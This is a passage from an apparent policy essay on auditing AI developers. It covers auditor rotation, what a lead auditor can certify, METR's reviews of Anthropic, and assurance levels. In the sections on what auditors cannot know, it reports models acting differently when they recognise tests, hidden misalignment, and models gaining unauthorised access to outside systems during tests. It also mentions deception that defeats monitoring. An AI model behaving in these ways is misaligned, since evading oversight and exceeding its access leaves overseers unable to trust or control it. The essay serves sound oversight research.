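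This may be because a change of firm loses much more knowledge. A new partner at the same firm inherits the team, the working papers and the firm's methods, so only one person has to learn the client's business. A new firm has to start again, often for a lower fee because it had to undercut its rivals. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that the quality of Italian companies' audited profits was lower in the first three years after a change of firm than in later years.

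Horton and colleagues' second explanation is that changing partners works only because a change of firm is coming. A new partner who corrects a colleague's mistake embarrasses their own firm, so the firm may prefer to leave the mistake uncorrected. But if a rival firm will take over within a few years and could expose the mistake, correcting it now is safer. This would explain why changing partners seemed to help in Italy but not in the United States. The researchers could not test this explanation because Italy never had partner rotation without firm rotation.

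Other Italian research suggests that an approaching change of firm affects the auditor's incentives. Clients there appointed an audit firm for three years and could renew the appointment twice. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016) found that auditors became more conservative in the third term, when they could no longer win a renewal. Cameran, Francis and colleagues found that audit firms worked harder and charged more in their final year. But Horton and colleagues found no improvement in reporting that year, so the extra work may not have changed the accounts.

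In the United States, Gipper and colleagues studied 431 changes of audit firm, none of them required by a rotation rule. In its first year, the new firm was more likely to report a serious weakness in the client's controls, and PCAOB inspectors were more likely to find fault with its audit. The new firms seem to have noticed more weaknesses but done worse work overall. But companies often have other problems when they change auditors, which could explain both results.

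Long relationships between companies and audit firms may also let errors go uncorrected for longer. CPA Practice Advisor (2018) describes a study by Singer and Zhang of 3,465 companies. For each extra year a company had kept its audit firm, up to ten years, misstatements went uncorrected about 2% longer. An error that would last 24 months under a first-year auditor would last about 28 months under a tenth-year one. Additional years beyond ten made no clear difference.

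American policymakers have repeatedly considered mandatory firm rotation and decided against it. Congress ordered a study in 2002, and the General Accounting Office concluded that rotation "may not be the most efficient way" to improve audits (quoted in Lennox, 2014, *Auditor tenure and rotation*). The PCAOB raised the idea again in 2011, the House of Representatives voted against it in 2013, and the PCAOB dropped it in early 2014.

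In AI auditing, a rule that requires a new lead auditor could also force a developer to change evaluators, because a small evaluator may have only one person who can lead an audit of a major developer.

### How many lead auditors AI would need

Suppose six developers each need one lead auditor, who may serve for five years and must then stay away from that developer for five. If lead auditors can move straight to a rival developer, six people are enough. Each moves to the next developer every five years, and nobody returns to a developer until 25 years after leaving it.

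If conflict-of-interest rules also bar them from auditing rivals during the cooling-off period, six people are always waiting and the field needs twelve. Adding a second reviewer for each audit, under the same limits, doubles the number:

| | Free to move to a rival | Barred from rivals while cooling off |
|---|---|---|
| Five years on, five off (US limits) | 6 | 12 |
| Seven years on, three off (EU limits) | 6 | 9 |
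| US limits, with a second reviewer | 12 | 24 |
| EU limits, with a second reviewer | 12 | 18 |

These are minimums, because they assume everybody waits and then comes back. Someone who has just spent five years inside a leading developer would have plenty of better offers, many of them from AI companies. The field would also need specialists in different risks.

Financial auditors often audit competing companies at different times, with a duty to keep each client's secrets. AI developers have more reason than those clients to object to this arrangement, because a lead auditor may have learned how a company trains its models or how a thief could steal them, and would still know this when auditing a competitor.

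But many of those secrets go out of date quickly. The rules could bar lead auditors from auditing a rival developer for one year after they rotate off, and from returning to the same developer for five. The six developers would then need at least eight lead auditors instead of twelve.

Rotating firms would be harder still, since only a few organisations can do this work. If four could audit a given developer and two were ruled out because they had recently advised it, excluding the current auditor would leave one candidate. That candidate could set its own price, and the developer would have no alternative if the work was poor.

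### Five years is a long time in AI

A lead auditor who started five years ago would have seen the developer replace its models many times. Knowledge of any one model goes out of date within months, so rotation should lose less expertise than it does in financial auditing. Knowledge of the organisation, such as who can overrule the safety team and which promised fixes the developer never made, stays useful for longer.

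Familiarity may also build faster in AI audits than in financial ones. A financial auditor who serves five years usually signs five annual reports on a company. Under the FRONTIER Act, the person leading an IVO's assessments of one very large developer would produce at least ten reports in that time and sign about twenty documents. A rotation limit could count reports instead of years.

An invented example shows how the best term depends on these two effects. Suppose a lead auditor finds 60% of serious flaws in the first year and 80% in later years, but becomes less willing to report them:

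| Year | Finds the flaw | Reports it once found | Finds and reports it | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 90% | 54% | 54% |
| 2 | 80% | 90% | 72% | 63% |
| 3 | 80% | 85% | 68% | 65% |
| 4 | 80% | 75% | 60% | 64% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 48% | 60% |

A three-year term gives the best average. If models changed so fast that experience raised the discovery rate only to 65%, a two-year term would be slightly better. But this result depends on the decline in willingness to report, and Gipper and colleagues found no sign of such a decline among American partners over five years. If the lead auditor's willingness to report stayed at 90%, each extra year would raise the average and there would be no reason to rotate.

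Nobody knows how quickly AI auditors become too trusting, so any fixed term a regulator set now would be a guess. The regulator could start with the five-year limit and shorten it if inspectors found that auditors' work got worse over their terms. A very short limit would be harder to correct, because it would use up scarce lead auditors before anyone had learned whether it helped.

### Rotating the reviewer instead

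A regulator could also keep the lead auditor in place and replace only the second reviewer, perhaps every year. The lead auditor would keep their knowledge of the developer, but would know that somebody new would soon question the main judgements. The six lead auditors could review each other's audits, so the field would need no extra people. No two should review each other in the same year, because each might go easy on the other. Developers would also have to let a rival's auditor see their secrets.

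The reviewer would need much more time than reviewers get in financial audits. In the PCAOB's records, a typical audit took more than 6,000 hours in total. The median lead partner spent 293 hours on an audit, and the median reviewing partner spent 51. In 51 hours, a reviewer can read the conclusions and question the team, but can hardly repeat a difficult test of an AI model.

Some evidence also suggests that a new reviewer is not enough. Gipper and colleagues found that when the lead and reviewing partners left together, the client was more likely to announce a restatement in the following year than after an ordinary change of partner. The new team was also more likely to report a serious weakness in the client's controls. A partner who stays may discourage a newcomer from reopening old questions, but firms may also replace both partners because something has already gone wrong.

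A new lead auditor or reviewer can check the earlier work only if the evidence still exists. The Illinois act does not require anyone to keep it, so a new lead auditor there might receive little more than the previous year's conclusions, and the old one would have little reason to fear what a successor might find.

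## What a lead auditor could certify about an AI developer

Even with complete files, a lead auditor can honestly certify only what the evidence can establish. Financial auditors can rely on accounting standards that define correct accounts, and on records of most transactions held by banks, customers and suppliers. An auditor of an AI developer has much less to rely on, so the wording of the signed statement matters a lot. It has to be limited enough for careful auditors to sign and specific enough to be proven wrong if it is false.

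### What AI auditors cannot yet know

Accounting standards specify when a company may record a sale, but no comparable rule specifies how to measure the risk that people lose control of an AI system, or how much of that risk is acceptable. Cotra, who has helped METR investigate an AI security incident, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that developers' claims about this risk are too imprecise to verify or disprove.

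Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows why a developer's safety claims are hard to certify. Anthropic argues that severe and widespread hidden misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, is "very unlikely", and that if it exists, the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. One reader could take "somewhat likely" to mean 55% and another 80%, and an auditor could agree with the claim without committing to either. Anthropic also updated two thresholds in its own safety framework after its previous risk report, whereas a company under financial audit does not write the changes to accounting standards.

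Tests often cannot show how much an AI model can do. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release, it used 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for an upper limit. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not establish a limit. METR still concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. But that conclusion relied partly on trends and on information from Anthropic, so it was weaker than a limit METR measured itself would have been.

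Models may also behave differently during a test. In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models took covert actions less often when they recognised a test. Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency and that an auditor's tests would reveal it 70% of the time. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls to about 3%. If the model can recognise the tests and they would therefore reveal the tendency only 35% of the time, clean results lower the chance only to about 7%. The auditor sees the same results in both cases and may not know which figure is right.

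Developers often have good reasons to restrict access. Anthropic explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. A financial auditor who cannot see important records must qualify the opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to similarly draw adverse conclusions when a developer refuses access without adequate justification. But an auditor has to know what to ask for before a developer can refuse it. A financial auditor knows that every company has bank statements, while an outside AI auditor may never hear of an unreleased model.

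Serious failures can also be rare enough to miss. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The company found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. While collecting transcripts to share with METR, it realised that the scan had missed some, including those containing the fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

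If each incident took up one transcript, an auditor who read a random million of the 481 million transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of finding an incident. A targeted search does much better, but Anthropic's first search was targeted and missed one. The episode also supports the case for outside scrutiny, since the company noticed its mistake while preparing to show its records to somebody else.

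### METR's October 2026 review

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The three reviewers, writing for METR, based their "relatively lightweight" review solely on the internal version of the report. They did not have the employee-like access that Anthropic had announced five days earlier for another METR team. They could judge whether Anthropic's argument made sense but could not check the facts behind it.

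Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. After reading examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, they also thought that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

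Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its feedback did not change their conclusions. The public can therefore read the full review, but not the examples that made the reviewers more worried about monitoring.

METR lists all three as contributors but does not name a lead. This is more than many audits disclose, but Illinois will require one person to certify the result, and no one person did so here. A lead auditor who doubts that their methods would detect a high risk cannot honestly guarantee that the risk is low. They could certify that they had read the internal report, that the omitted examples supported their view of the monitoring, and that "low" was their best guess.

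Readers would also want to know about the reviewers' relationship with the company. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough to check Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. The post quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Accountants with such close personal ties would often have to withdraw from an audit. The October review criticised Anthropic's evidence, which counts against the idea that METR simply protects the company, but it could still have been gentler than a review by people without those ties.

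### More access and less published evidence

METR published a much deeper assessment of Anthropic two weeks later. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic provided free access to its models for the work.

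The staff estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The range is wide partly because the estimate depends on the method. Anthropic's scores on one index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

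METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that the redactions had affected its evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The report credits METR as an organisation and lists no individuals.

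The November team saw far more than the October reviewers but could show readers less of what it relied on. Outsiders can check the reasoning themselves when the evidence is public, so it matters less who signed. With secret evidence, they have to trust the people who saw it, and an inspector who could read the redacted material would be much more useful than a name alone.

Redactions do not always remove so much. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to the conclusions of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In March, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's redactions to an earlier report against four criteria. Sizov's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) describes newer terms under which Anthropic cannot veto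 METR's publications and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Differences between the public and private versions of a report can affect its main conclusion. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August report described a large AI-driven speed-up of the company's research, but less than a doubling. In the private version, the company's central estimate was a factor just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's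 early warning threshold.

Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to developers. This would do more for accountability than a signature, but some secrets about AI development are dangerous to publish.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much checking lies behind an audit's conclusion:

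| Level | Typical engagement | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months on one system | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company conceals |
| 2, moderate | At least several months, covering systems and company practices | Negligence; selective use of favourable test results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
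| 3, high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, with inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

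In METR's October review, the reviewers tested no models and relied on one document, which is less access than level 1 normally involves. The eleven-week assessment was closer to level 2 in its use of interviews and internal data, but it addressed a narrower question than a full audit would. Printing the level beside a signature would help readers see how much two similar-looking approvals differ.

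The levels also address what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the company as a whole. An auditor's finding that a chatbot has strong safeguards could be correct even if a more capable internal model has few. A finding can also go out of date within days if the developer connects the model to a new tool or relaxes a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse automatically once an important condition fails.

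The levels mostly describe time, access and methods, so a high level does not mean that the auditor was good. A careless auditor with complete access could still miss the main problem. By signing, the lead auditor could at least confirm that the team had done the work required for its level, and an inspector could check this.

### Accreditation and oversight of auditors

Brundage and colleagues also propose an accreditation programme and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The programme would certify auditors at different levels and add endorsements for specialties, so an auditor endorsed for cybersecurity would need a separate endorsement to audit a company's protections against biological weapons. The non-profit would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could hold auditors accountable, for instance by revoking their accreditation. At level 3, an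 oversight body would also receive the unredacted report and could inspect the audit.

This would fill much of the gap left by the Illinois act, but the levels call for accredited organisations rather than accredited people. If an organisation lost its accreditation, the lead auditor could still move to another, as they could under the FRONTIER Act. Lawmakers could prevent this by having the programme also accredit lead auditors individually.

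The field may not be ready to decide who deserves accreditation. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) screened 4,259 documents and analysed 58 on audits of how AI components interact with each other, with other systems and with their surroundings. More than half of the 58 did not specify an auditor role. Nearly two-thirds described audits in which several kinds of participant shared responsibility, often without making clear who led the process or answered for the outcome. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification.

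These figures describe the research literature more than current practice at leading developers. Davis and colleagues searched in late 2024. About two-thirds of the documents proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one, and fewer than 30% dealt with general-purpose, generative or multimodal AI. Healthcare was the most common application. Sharing the work can also be sensible. In one study of AI for radiology, for example, a radiologist and a data scientist had to spend hours together reading every case the AI got wrong. But a law requiring a lead auditor's signature assumes a role that much of this literature has not defined.

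### Three possible certificates

Lawmakers could ask a lead auditor to sign at least three different statements:

| Certificate | Can one person honestly sign it? | Could an inspector show it was false? | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The system is safe" | No, except for a very narrow definition of "safe" | Rarely | Overconfidence and luck |
| "The developer followed its framework" | Usually, if the framework is specific | Often | Careful compliance, but also weak or vague frameworks |
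| "These tests were run with this access, these limits and these conflicts" | Yes, with specialists covering their own parts | Usually | Honest records, but also easy tests |

Nobody can honestly sign an unqualified statement that an advanced AI system is safe. Adding a probability would make the statement more honest but barely easier to check. Suppose one auditor puts the chance of a catastrophe in the coming year at 1% and another puts it at 10%. A year without a catastrophe is only 1.1 times as likely under the first estimate as under the second, so it would be weak evidence for the first. A catastrophe is ten times as likely under the second estimate, but the first could still have been right.

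Requiring auditors to certify safety would also tend to select the wrong people. The people who best understand the limits of the tests would refuse to sign or demand a lot of money, and the work would go to people with fewer doubts. The FRONTIER Act avoids part of this problem because it has the IVO's partner certify the report's accuracy rather than the model's safety, though the IVO must still judge in the report whether the safeguards are adequate.

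Certifying that a developer followed its framework is much easier, provided the framework contains definite promises. If it requires a particular test before every release, an inspector can check the dates, but if it requires "appropriate" monitoring, the auditor and the inspector may disagree about what counts. A numerical threshold does not always help. If a framework required extra safeguards once AI doubled the pace of a company's research, an estimated speedup of 1.97 times would leave the auditor with very little confidence about whether the threshold had been reached.

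An auditor can also sign such a certificate in good faith and be wrong. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers (automated filters meant to catch dangerous requests) had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months. An auditor who visited in the sixth month might have found every written procedure in place. An inspector would then need to ask whether the auditor had tested the filter or only read about it.

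A compliance certificate gives developers a reason to promise less, because a modest framework is easier to follow than an ambitious one. The auditor could reduce this problem by reporting which promises the developer kept, which it broke and which were too vague to check. Readers would learn a lot from knowing, for example, that 12 of a framework's 30 promises were too vague to check.

The most defensible certificate covers what the audit team did: which tests it ran, on which version of the model, what it asked for and did not get, and what ties its members had to the developer. One person can check most of this. An inspector can compare the certificate with test logs, emails and financial records, and it would be plainly false if it hid a conflict of interest or described a test that was never run. METR already publishes much of this information about its access, payment and redactions,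 so having a named person certify it would be only a small step.

Ordinary errors would also be easier to prove. In its review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a negative one. An inspector could prove such an error without deciding how dangerous the models were. METR itself reached quite different verdicts on the evidence and the risk. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

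This certificate can be true and still useless. An auditor who ran three easy tests could describe them accurately, and would have a reason to avoid a hard test that might produce an awkward result. Judging people by their process carries this kind of risk. To reduce it, lawmakers could require a minimum set of tests and a list of the important risks that the team did not examine.

Readers would still want to know what the auditor thinks of the risk, so the lead auditor could add an opinion, clearly separated from the certified facts, and explain what evidence would have changed it. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about share offerings, the US Supreme Court held that even an opinion can mislead investors if the speaker does not really hold it or leaves out important facts about how they reached it. An inspector of AI audits could apply a similar test by comparing the published opinion with the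 team's notes.

### Signatures for a team of specialists

A lead auditor who signs for a whole team relies on work they may not understand. Suppose specialists in biology, cybersecurity, model behaviour and company governance are each 95% sure of their conclusions. If their errors are independent, the lead auditor can be only about 81% sure that all four are right.

Specialists could sign their own parts instead. In financial auditing, American standards let a lead firm divide responsibility with another firm, as long as it states clearly in its report which part the other firm audited. International standards generally make the lead firm responsible for the whole audit. Dividing responsibility gives a more accurate picture of who knew what, but it creates gaps between the parts. For example, the biologist and the cybersecurity team might each assume that the other had checked who could switch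 off the biological filter.

The lead auditor should therefore sign for combining the parts: choosing the specialists, covering the gaps between them and resolving contradictions. Brundage and colleagues similarly want the lead auditor at level 2 to coordinate the work and take responsibility for it. They also suggest that a developer could show its most sensitive information to only part of the team. If the lead auditor is not allowed to see that material, a team member who has seen it should sign for the conclusions drawn from it.

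Specialists will sometimes disagree with the lead auditor. Brinsa's summary of the November assessment attributes the main estimate to "most" of the METR staff who worked on it, so readers can see that the team was not unanimous. American auditing standards require teams to document disagreements about important conclusions and how they resolved them, though the public does not see these records. A record of dissent would protect a junior auditor who had objected to a lenient finding, and would show an inspector where to look first.

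If team members expected penalties for any missed flaw, they might also all record doubts about everything to protect themselves. Requiring dissenters to name the conclusion they dispute, give reasons and propose a further test would make empty objections harder to write. The developer should learn the substance of a dissent so that it can fix the problem, but it does not need to know who wrote it.

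Publishing a signer's name may be unwise when that person knows how to defeat a model's safeguards or steal the model. A regulator could keep the names confidential and publish a permanent code number for each signer, much as audit reports in Quebec included partners' permit numbers. Readers could then tell which audits the same person signed, and the regulator could still question or suspend that person. The developer would still know who the signer was, and other experts might guess because the field is so small.

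Most signers would not need this protection. A team could publish the lead auditor's name and keep only the biosecurity specialist's confidential, or release a name once the information that made publishing it dangerous was out of date. The person at risk should make the request, and the regulator should decide on it. If the developer or the audit firm could decide, either might use security as an excuse to hide an auditor with a record of lenient reports.
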